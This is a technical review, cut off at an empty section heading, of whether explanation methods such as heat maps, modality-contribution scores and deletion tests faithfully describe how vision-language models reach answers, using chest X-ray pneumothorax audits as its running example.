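# Faithfulness of explanation methods for vision-language models in high-stakes audits

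## What vision-language models are asked to explain, and what makes an explanation faithful

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images and text together and produce text or choose among answers. Developers propose them for work such as reading medical scans, where a wrong answer can injure someone, and auditors want to know what a given answer was based on. Explanations meant to show this include pictures that mark important regions of the image, scores for how much each input contributed, and reasons that the model writes out. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's answer. Many explanations look right to a specialist but are not faithful.

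Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, gave four VLMs the same chest X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, and asked whether the film showed evidence of the condition. MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, answered "Yes" and added that the lung appeared collapsed and that a pleural line, the visible edge of a collapsed lung, was present. Suppose the software also returns a heat map, which marks the image regions that some method scores as important to the answer, and the map highlights the affected side of the chest. Suppose the film also shows a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. To an auditor, the "Yes" could then have come from the lung, the tube, or the wording of the question.

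The tube is a serious candidate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied an image classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, the public collection that also supplied Kale and Bajwa's film. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive film above a random negative one, was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. Because a drain is a treatment, it is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not valid evidence for it. The patients without drains are untreated and in the most danger.

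VLMs vary in how much they rely on chest drains as a shortcut. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite earlier work in which six models that match images to text all did better on films with drains. Their own test, on the image-processing half of one such model, found a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Even that gap is uncertain, because three of the five films they inspected by eye had a drain but were labelled as having none.

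The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as anything in the image. When Kale and Bajwa used their default question, the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision found 1 of 432 lung nodules. When they required a one-word answer, it flagged 79% of them, but its false alarm rate rose by about as much, so it was barely better at distinguishing films with nodules from those without.

### From image and question to answer

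MedGemma has a common design. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) describes an image encoder with about 400 million parameters that takes the film at 896 × 896 pixels and turns it into 256 tokens, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the model can process. The tokens form a 16 × 16 grid, so each one corresponds to a square about 56 pixels wide, but only loosely, because the encoder mixes information between squares. A token from the corner of the film may carry information about the middle.

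The words of the question also become tokens, and the language model receives image and text as one sequence, which it passes through 34 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw in information from other positions, with weights that set how much each one contributes. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

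For a yes/no question the auditor can therefore read more than the word that came out. Kale and Bajwa take the probabilities of the two candidate words at the first position of the reply and compute

P(Yes) = P_Yes / (P_Yes + P_No)

along with the margin, log P_Yes − log P_No, which is positive when the model leans towards "Yes". Many explanation methods need a graded quantity of this kind, since what they explain is a rise or fall in it.

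Kale and Bajwa instructed the models to answer "Yes" or "No" first and then give their reasons. MedGemma produced its "Yes" before its sentence about the pleural line, so that sentence cannot have contributed to the answer and can at best describe something that did.

### The kinds of explanation

- Attention-based heat maps display the weights with which the model drew on each image token. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, take the weights from the last text token to MedGemma's 256 image tokens and average them over layers 10 to 20.
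- Gradient-based heat maps show how fast the answer's score would change with a tiny change in each pixel or internal value.
- Perturbation-based heat maps hide or replace parts of the input and record how the score moves. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts, belong to this family.
- Concept-based explanations score things that have names. With one such method, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, among the top concepts behind a model's sorting of chest films into normal and abnormal.
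- Prompted heat maps come from asking the model where the finding is. In *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-5 both placed one patient's pneumothorax at the shoulder.
- Modality scores state how much the image and the text each contributed. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, found that text contributed more than the image in every model and task they examined, though the image counted for more while the models were writing explanations than while they were answering.
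- Written explanations are the model's reasons in words, either after the answer or before it. Reasoning that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought, and it can influence the answer, though nothing guarantees that it does.

A heat map compares regions of the image with one another, so it will usually have a brightest region even if the image as a whole made no difference to the answer. In the example, the map could have highlighted the chest even if the model answered from the wording alone. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) makes the same criticism of pairs of maps, one for the image and one for the text. Given an X-ray and a doctor's notes, a model might predict pneumonia only from the word "cough". A heat map highlighting the lungs, shown beside the highlighted word, would still suggest that the model had used both the X-ray and the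 notes.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

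Kale and Bajwa's X-ray example supports this. The other three models gave reasons as fluent as MedGemma's, but two of them reported no pneumothorax when there was one. HuatuoGPT-Vision described well-expanded lungs and no shift in the centre of the chest. The same two models did not detect pneumothorax in any of the 432 films that had it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. A radiologist who looks at the film and agrees that there is a pleural line has confirmed a fact about the patient, not about how the model reached its answer. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation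 when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, but they would learn nothing about how the system worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as a separate quality from faithfulness.

In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) split an explanation into evidence taken from the model and the meaning a person attaches to it. The attention weights behind a heat map are real evidence from the model, but going from "the weight here was high" to "this region decided the answer" is an interpretation that needs testing.

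Few explanations will pass such a test in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong about some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think that hunting for counterexamples has become unproductive, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. For an auditor, this means that a method can still be useful after one failure, but good results on enlarged hearts don't justify trusting it on pneumothorax.

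### Behaviour and internal computation

Nobody has a record of a VLM's true reasoning to check an explanation against, so most tests rely on interventions, which are changes to the input to see whether the output changes. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it agrees with how the model responds to these changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan define a heat map as faithful if the model uses the image and the map highlights the regions that change the answer when hidden.

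Behavioural tests are limited by the interventions that someone thinks to try. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier whose training data paired every pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with a chest drain. If the healthy patients in such data have no drains, a model that detects drains gives the same answers as one that detects collapsed lungs. Their answers differ only on an X-ray that shows one feature without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is not true of these two models.

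A second common assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fits VLMs poorly, because much of a question's effect on the answer depends on the accompanying image. Such joint effects are called interactions.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a typical behavioural test for written explanations. It edits the model's stated reason to support a different answer, gives the model the edited reason in a new session, and counts the explanation as faithful if the answer follows the edit. But a model that goes along with whatever text it receives would pass, even if the stated reason had played no part in the original answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that all such tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs. They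 regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since the parts of a model that produce the answer might not even overlap with those that produce the explanation.

The objection is correct, but it matters more for some audits than for others. If an auditor wants to know whether the model's answer stays the same when the drain is removed, that is a question about behaviour, and a well-made intervention answers it directly. Internal evidence becomes important when the auditor needs to draw conclusions about untested films. It can also reveal information that is missing from the output. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the two models that missed every pneumothorax, wrote that the film showed no gap between lung and chest wall. Yet a simple classifier that Kale and Bajwa trained on the model's internal states could recover the presence of pneumothorax. They take this to mean that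 the model represents the finding and suppresses it at the output. The result does establish that the information was there. It is less clear whether the model used it, because this kind of classifier can pick up information that the rest of the model ignores.

### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a system and the methods behind it meet stated requirements. The choice of explanation methods depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

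| Access | What it adds | Explanations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Answers and written reasons | Written explanations, prompted heat maps, perturbation tests that count changed answers |
| Answer probabilities | How strongly the model favoured each answer | Finer perturbation heat maps, many modality scores, concept tests based on a fall in probability |
| Weights | Attention, gradients, internal states | Attention-based and gradient-based heat maps, classifiers trained on internal states |

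If hiding one square of the film lowers P(Yes) from 0.9 to 0.7, an auditor who sees only the model's text records no change. Interfaces also differ in which probabilities they provide. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a concept-based method that blanks out one anatomical region at a time and measures how much less probable the model's original reply becomes. This requires the probability of a fixed piece of text, but according to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), some commercial interfaces gave probabilities only for text the model had just generated, and others gave no usable ones.

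Audit reports often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but these terms are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the whole system, including its weights, while *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that the term sometimes covers access to only a classifier's raw output scores. It therefore helps to check what the auditor could actually obtain. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often work from queries alone, while a developer's own staff may see everything. Xiong and colleagues, however, tested only open models, because attention and gradient methods need internal states. As a result, much of what is known about the heat maps these methods produce concerns models whose internals outsiders can inspect.

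Casper and colleagues argue that explanations built from queries alone are often unreliable, partly because they can fail to identify which inputs caused the output. But in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access completed an entire routine audit of clinical prediction networks without their weights. It also reported the networks' noise as faithfully as their real structure, so a person still had to judge which findings mattered. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they show how the system behaves. That seems right for behavioural questions, and access to weights does not by itself make a heat map faithful.

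Casper and colleagues add another category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In the pneumothorax case, such access may be more useful than any heat map. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem by reading through errors and relabelling films.

### What an auditor can ask

Replacing a patient's chest film with a healthy patient's tests whether the model's answer depends on the image. If the model still answers "Yes", the answer did not depend on the original patient's lung, and a heat map of the original film can explain little about it.

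A heat map is at least the right kind of answer to the question of which part of an image mattered, but it may be too coarse. A chest drain often lies close to the edge of the collapsed lung, so one highlighted square can cover both. A written explanation may be no more decisive. One model reply printed in *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) describes a dark space beside the lung with a curved tube nearby, and concludes that this is most consistent with pneumothorax. The reply mentions both the space and the tube, so a reader can't tell which one the model based its answer on.

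To test whether the answer would change if that part changed, an auditor needs counterfactuals, which are copies of the film altered in only one respect. One copy has the drain erased, and another has the lung restored to health with the drain left in place. The second is needed because if the answer stays "Yes" without the drain, the model did not need the drain on this film, but a drain might still be enough to produce a "Yes" on another.

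MedGemma's remark about the pleural line can be true of the X-ray and still have nothing to do with the model's answer. The remark is faithful only if the "Yes" depended on that line, and a heatmap that highlights the correct lung does not show that it did.

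## How modality contribution is defined, and why definitions disagree

An auditor who doubts that a model used the film may want a single number for how much of the answer came from the image and how much from the text. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and their values can differ severalfold for the same model and film because "contribution" has more than one reasonable meaning. With only two inputs, a reader can check the differences by hand.

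### Three definitions of contribution

The auditor chooses a score that the model gives for any input, such as P(Yes) for a question about pneumothorax, and runs the model four times: with both image and text intact, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither. These runs give the scores v(both), v(image), v(text) and v(none). The model usually needs something in place of a removed input. This replacement is called the baseline, and it could be a grey picture or another patient's film.

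The image's contribution can then mean any of these:

- the effect of adding the image alone, v(image) − v(none)
- the effect of removing the image from the full input, v(both) − v(text)
- the Shapley value, which with two inputs is the average of the adding and removing effects

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the image and the text, and each one's value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. The main attraction of Shapley values is that the two values add up to v(both) − v(none), which the other two definitions don't guarantee.

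The removing effect minus the adding effect is the interaction:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

The interaction between the two inputs is positive (synergy) when together they raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they raise it by less.

Suppose a chest X-ray plainly shows a collapsed lung and the doctor's note also mentions one. The two inputs are redundant because either is enough for a "Yes". The scores might be 0.1 with neither input, 0.8 with the image alone, 0.8 with the text alone and 0.9 with both.

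| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image added alone | 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Image removed | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Image's Shapley value | (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 | −0.6 |

All three contributions are correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the film could have produced the answer without the note needs the 0.7, and one who wants to know what happens when the film is missing or corrupted needs the 0.1. The Shapley value of 0.4 is the average of the two, and no single change to the input in this example moves the score by that amount.

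Published scores often measure the effect of removing a modality without calling it that. *SHAPE* (2022) makes this point about the perceptual score, an earlier accuracy-based measure of what a modality contributes when all the others are already present. Agarwal's proposed measure of modality influence is also a removal effect, taken as an absolute value. In the redundant case, it would give 0.1 each for the film and the note, and a hasty reader might conclude that neither mattered much.

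### When image and text change places

The three definitions do agree on which modality is ahead. Subtract the text's contribution from the image's, and under each definition the result is v(image) − v(text). For removal, for example,

[v(both) − v(text)] − [v(both) − v(image)] = v(image) − v(text)

So if two studies use the same four scores and keep the signs, they will agree on whether image or text contributed more, and by what margin.

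Definitions can disagree because some drop the signs of the contributions. Suppose a model's score is 0.5 with neither input, 0.6 with only the image, 0.8 with only the text and 0.4 with both. Each input raises the score by itself, but together they lower it, which could happen if the model lowers its score when the film and note don't match.

| Definition | Image | Text | Larger with signs | Larger without signs |
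|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added alone | +0.1 | +0.3 | Text | Text |
| Removed | −0.4 | −0.2 | Text | Image |
| Shapley value | −0.15 | +0.05 | Text | Image |

The text's contribution is 0.2 higher than the image's in every row, but a study that reports only absolute values would find text dominance if it added inputs and image dominance if it removed them.

The baseline can also reverse the order, because it changes v(image) and v(text). Suppose the model gives 0.9 with both inputs and 0.6 when the note is blank. With a grey picture in place of the film it gives 0.7, so the text leads by 0.1. With a healthy patient's film it gives 0.2, so the image leads by 0.4. Both are sensible tests, but the first measures the effect of removing the evidence of a collapsed lung, while the second measures the effect of replacing it with evidence against one.

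Removing the text is harder still. If the text includes the question, removing all of it leaves the model with nothing to answer, and the score may drop sharply for that reason alone. An auditor who wants to measure the contribution of the doctor's note should remove only the note and keep the question.

The third cause is the size of the pieces being scored. Many methods score each image patch and each word separately, then add up the scores by modality. Even when every sign is kept, these totals may differ from the Shapley values computed with the whole image and the whole text as two players. For example, a model's score might be 0.1 with neither input, 0.1 with the image alone, 0.2 with the text alone and 0.8 with both. With two players, the text has a Shapley value of 0.4 and the image 0.3. If the image is cut into two halves, and the model gets nothing from one half without the other,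 the text gets 0.3 and each half gets 0.2, so the image leads by 0.4 to 0.3. This happens because Shapley values split a joint effect equally among the pieces that produced it, and the image now has two pieces. If the image were cut into 16 patches, all of them necessary, its share would rise to about 81%, although the model's behaviour would be the same.

### MM-SHAP and what its absolute values conceal

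*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) proposed what has become a standard modality score. Two earlier studies, which had only one model in common, had reached opposite conclusions about whether image or text matters more. Gat and colleagues swapped images or captions for others and found that text mattered more, while Frank and colleagues deleted parts of the input and found that vision mattered more.

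Parcalabescu and Frank blame the disagreement on the use of accuracy as the score. If a model gets a question wrong both with and without the image, its accuracy doesn't change and the image seems irrelevant, though the model may have relied on it and misread it. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture. A model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will usually reject it again after a swap, so we learn nothing from the swap. These objections are sound, but the two studies also differed in their baselines and in what they asked the models to predict. Either difference alone could have reversed the order.

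MM-SHAP works from the model's output, such as the probability of its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. It treats every text token and image patch as a player. For player j among n players, the Shapley value is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other players. The number of sets doubles with each extra player, so the method samples 2n + 1 of them. It hides words behind a mask token and sets hidden patches to zero, which makes them black. The text's share is then

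T-SHAP = Σ_text |φ_j| / ( Σ_text |φ_j| + Σ_image |φ_j| )

and the image's share, V-SHAP, is the remainder. To keep the number of pieces from deciding the result, Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens, usually 16. This is fairer than a fixed grid, but it also means that a longer question leads to a finer division of the image.

MM-SHAP drops the signs of token contributions because it is meant to measure whether a token was active, regardless of the direction in which it pushed the answer. That is a reasonable aim, but it poorly suits an auditor who wants to know what supported the answer. Suppose a patch with a chest drain adds 0.3 to P(Yes), a patch of normal lung subtracts 0.3, and the text adds 0.2. The image's net contribution is zero, but MM-SHAP gives it 75% of the total (0.6 out of 0.8).

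*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. It computes Shapley values for vision, audio and text, with accuracy as the score and corrupted inputs as the baseline. For Gemini 2.0 on synthetic test items, the values were 0.07 for vision, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text, so clean audio lowered accuracy on average. Percentage shares computed from absolute values would give audio 43% of the total, almost as much as text. The benchmark omits percentage shares when any value is negative, which seems the right policy.

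A share also doesn't show how large the effects are. Contributions of 0.03 and 0.01 produce the same 75% as contributions of 0.6 and 0.2, even if the smaller pair could not have changed an answer. Sampling distorts the share further, because an irrelevant patch will get a small positive estimate in some runs and a small negative one in others, and taking absolute values counts both as contribution.

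Parcalabescu and Frank applied this measure to six older models that score how well images and texts match or choose among answers, and found that the models did not all lean towards the same modality. CLIP was balanced, LXMERT leaned towards the image, and the ALBEF models leaned towards text.

### Text dominance in models that generate answers

The balance looked very different in models that write their answers. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to four open 7-billion-parameter models released between October 2023 and August 2024. The table gives the text's percentage share on 100 questions about everyday photographs from the VQA dataset, and each model's accuracy when it answered directly.

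| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Chain of thought | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 | 61 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

Text shares for answers were just as high on the other datasets, including multiple-choice tasks where the model had to pick the caption that matched a picture.

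mPLUG-Owl3 got 86% of the questions right, which would be hard to do without using the photographs, so a text share of 85% doesn't mean that the image hardly mattered. The text share is probably high because the text gives a generating model both the question and the form the reply should take. The multiple-choice prompts, for instance, end by opening a bracket for the letter of the answer. Masking those last words would probably make any letter less likely, and MM-SHAP would count the drop as a contribution from text. The published figures don't separate such instructions from the content of the question, so it is unclear how much of the text share comes from the instructions.

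For an auditor, the more important finding may be that the models use the image more when explaining an answer than when giving it. On VQA, the difference was 2 to 28 percentage points when the explanation was written after the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would make little use of the image to answer and then use it to explain the answer. MedGemma's remark about the pleural line could be an example.

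They also report that the shift towards the image was larger for chains of thought than for explanations written after the answer. This was true of all four models on the caption tasks but only two on VQA, where LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's text share was slightly higher in chains of thought and mPLUG-Owl3's was the same in both.

Part of the shift could come from the method. It computes a set of Shapley values for each output token, rescales each set, and averages the sets with their signs before taking absolute values. If an input has a positive value for one output token and a negative value for another, the two partly cancel. This can happen in a long explanation but not in a one-word answer. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that output length does not explain the shift, because they keep the numbers of text tokens and image patches similar. But that doesn't address cancellation across output tokens.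 They also say they can't guarantee that plain averaging is the best choice.

Newer work suggests that a model has no single text share. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave six open-weight VLMs a picture of one arithmetic problem and the text of another, so that the two inputs supported different answers. They then made one input progressively harder to read. Five of the six models shifted away from degraded text more strongly than from degraded images. In their other tests, which included charts paired with conflicting reports, how much the models relied on each input varied with the task, the model and the way the output was scored. A text share measured on photographs is therefore weak evidence of a model's text share on chest X-rays.

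### Methods that report the interaction separately

Shapley values give half of the interaction to the image and half to the text, and then it is no longer visible. InterSHAP, from Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, takes it out again. With two modalities, what remains for each is simply the effect of adding it alone. For a single case the score is

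InterSHAP = |interaction| / ( |image alone| + |text alone| + |interaction| )

Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data. A trained network scored 0.2% when one modality held all the information, and 98.0% when the label depended on whether exactly one of two hidden values was 1, which made each modality useless without the other.

The network's score was also high, at 38.6%, on data designed without synergy, in which both modalities repeated the same information. The redundant film and note give a similar score of 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 30%. Because InterSHAP drops the sign, a high value can mean that the inputs complement or duplicate each other.

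*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on one dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on another, and presents this as strong evidence of richer complementary interactions. But the increases are equally consistent with more redundancy. *InfMasking* (2026) reports an increase from 0.25% to 8.91% on one dataset and describes it more carefully as a higher share of interaction.

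Averaging can also hide interactions. For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages the signed values before dropping the sign, so synergy on half the films can cancel redundancy on the other half. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this to keep masking errors from inflating the result, and they also provide a version for single cases. An auditor would want that version because the average could hide an interaction that matters for a rare diagnosis. Something similar happened in their own medical data, with a network that sorted blood-forming cells by type from RNA and protein measurements. Interactions made up only 1.9% of its behaviour overall, but for one rare type (97 of the 7,132 cells), the interaction accounted for 0.45 of a 0.52 rise in probability.

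The baseline also affects interaction shares. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) show this in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, using models that predict survival from tissue images and gene activity. In one model, the interaction share was 3.03% when they replaced a missing input with its average, 3.51% when they used another patient's data, and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the higher share with zeros to inputs unlike anything in the training data. MM-SHAP's black patches raise the same concern.

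Even InterSHAP has more than one formula. Swift and colleagues illustrate theirs with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.05. They compare half the interaction with the full Shapley values, which gives just over 2%. For the same scores, the original formula gives 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, keep the sign and work at a finer scale. They divide the image into 49 patches, estimate an interaction for every pair of patch and word, and sum the positive and negative values separately. The synergy ratio is the positive total divided by the sum of both totals. In one example, the model correctly diagnosed a patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a genetic condition with distinctive facial features. The positive interactions lay on the eyes and the groove above the lip, where a specialist would look. This makes the map plausible, but they did not test whether changing those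 regions would change the diagnosis.

The ratio is difficult to interpret. In one example, it was 0.41 when a model correctly answered "No" to whether both dogs in a photograph were white. In another, it was 0.62 when the model named the wrong colour for a bottle top. Wang and Wang explain the first as useful filtering of misleading evidence and the second as spurious synergy, but they knew the correct answers when they assigned those meanings. The average ratio was close to one half for both everyday photographs (0.515) and faces of patients with rare diseases (0.517), even though the two models differed in accuracy by 12 points.

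A negative interaction is ambiguous even when the sign is reported, and Wang and Wang describe it as conflict or redundancy. The redundant film and note, which agree, had an interaction of −0.6, while the conflicting pair, which lowered the score when combined, had −0.5. A reader needs the four underlying scores to tell the two cases apart.

MultiSHAP also covers only pairs, so it can miss an effect that needs two patches and a word together. It took 70 seconds per example on a laptop at its usual setting, with a small model. Other methods weight the combinations differently. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted Banzhaf interactions, which are related to the Shapley approach, for models that score how well an image matches a text. With two inputs, the weighted Banzhaf value can fall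 anywhere between the adding effect and the removing effect, depending on the weight chosen.

Reporting interactions alongside contributions is often better than reporting contributions alone. *Lluna* (2026) does so for a model that takes video, audio and subtitles. On one task, the subtitles had an average Shapley value of −0.007, effectively zero, but positive interactions of about 0.029 with each of the other inputs. Judged by contribution alone, the subtitles would have seemed to play no part.

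### Information decomposition

Another approach measures how much each modality reveals about the output across a whole dataset. It uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition divides the information that image and text together carry about the output into four parts: what only the image provides (U_image), what only the text provides (U_text), what either provides alone (redundancy, R), and what appears only when both are known (synergy, S).

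These parts clarify the earlier definitions. Let the score v be the information that a set of inputs carries about the output, with v(none) = 0. Then

- adding the image alone gives U_image + R
- removing the image gives U_image + S
- the Shapley value is U_image + (R + S)/2
- the interaction is S − R

The definitions treat shared and joint information differently. An interaction of zero might mean that the modalities work independently, or that large amounts of synergy and redundancy offset each other.

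*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) applies the decomposition to a model's internal states. It groups the image, text and output representations into clusters and estimates the four parts from how often the clusters occur together. On VQA, the text's share ranged from 54% to 61% across four models, far below the 85% to 97% from MM-SHAP. The two studies used different models, but one pair is similar. The text's share was 59% for LLaVA-1.5 with this method and 87% with MM-SHAP for BakLLaVA, which uses the LLaVA-1.5 design with a different language model. A gap this large probably comes more from the definitions than from the models.

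Amit and colleagues describe their measure as capturing interactions, but the final score is U_text / (U_text + U_image), which leaves out redundancy (R) and synergy (S). If image and text are fully redundant, or useful only in combination, both unique parts are zero and the score is undefined. In one of their checks, replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's share only from 57.4% to 52.3%, and it is hard to say what a 52% contribution from filler would mean.

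The approach records which internal states and outputs occur together, without changing an input to see what follows. As with the pneumothorax signal in Qwen2.5-VL, this can't show whether the model used the information, which is a more basic limit for audits. The approach also requires access to those internal states.

### What a modality score must state

"The answer was 80% text" has no definite meaning until the auditor knows how the figure came about. A usable report would give at least the following:

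- The output scored, including which answer and on what scale. P(No) is 1 − P(Yes), so scoring "No" in place of "Yes" reverses every sign and the order of image and text. Wang and Wang describe their score as belonging to the model's predicted answer but define it with the correct one, and these differ whenever the model is wrong. Scale matters for interactions: scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 give an interaction of +0.3 in probabilities and −0.12 in logarithms of those probabilities.
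- The baseline for each modality, and whether removing the text also removed the question. Results from a second baseline would show how much depends on the choice.
- The unit, meaning whole modalities, patches or tokens, and whether the figure is a total or an average. *When Language Overrules* (2025) compares the average attention on a text token with that on an image token. If a 20-token question got five times as much attention per token as a 256-token image, this index would show strong text dominance, though the image would have 72% of the attention in total.
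- The treatment of sign, including whether positive and negative values cancelled within a film or across films.
- The treatment of interaction, meaning whether the method reports it separately, splits it between the modalities or discards it.

For two modalities, a simpler safeguard is to publish the four scores for each film. Any reader can then compute all three contributions and the interaction, with or without signs, and can tell redundancy from conflict. This takes four model runs per film for each baseline. Swift and colleagues needed about three minutes on an ordinary graphics card to do this for 575 patients with one of their small models. A large VLM would take longer, but far less time than scoring every patch-word pair.

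## Comparing explanation methods by removing parts of the input

If a heat map marks the edge of a collapsed lung, an auditor can hide that edge and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers have used this idea to score and rank explanation methods, but they designed the usual scores for models that take only images. A VLM may keep the same answer because of the text, even when the important part of the image is hidden, and the scores are then misleading.

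### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two standard tests, deletion and insertion, as an alternative to comparing heat maps with boxes that people draw around objects. A model might recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a heat map that correctly marked the road would then score poorly against a box drawn around the car.

Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches of the image by the importance that the heat map gives them.
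2. Replace the most important few with a baseline, such as plain grey, and record the probability of the model's original answer.
3. Repeat until none of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and take the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from the baseline image and restores the most important parts first, so a large area is good.

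Suppose a chest film is divided into four squares. One shows the edge of the collapsed lung, one shows a chest drain, and two show nothing relevant. Heat map A ranks the squares in that order, and heat map B ranks them in reverse. The table gives P(Yes) after each step.

| Test | Start | 1 square | 2 squares | 3 squares | 4 squares | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
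| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Map A scores better on both tests. Some papers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates methods by this difference and presents a method that optimises the two areas directly. A high score is weak evidence for such a method, because it was designed to optimise that score.

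The deletion score depends only on how a map ranks the squares, so a map that gives the lung edge 90% of the importance scores the same as one that gives it 30%, as long as both rank the squares alike. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out formally, also takes the size of the importance scores into account. It treats them as predictions of how far the output will fall when parts of the input change, and averages the squared errors. In the example, scores of 0.6 for the lung edge and 0.2 for the drain predict every fall exactly. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 would do equally well on deletion but predict only half of each fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes faithfulness measures as inequivalent, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

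### What the scores depend on

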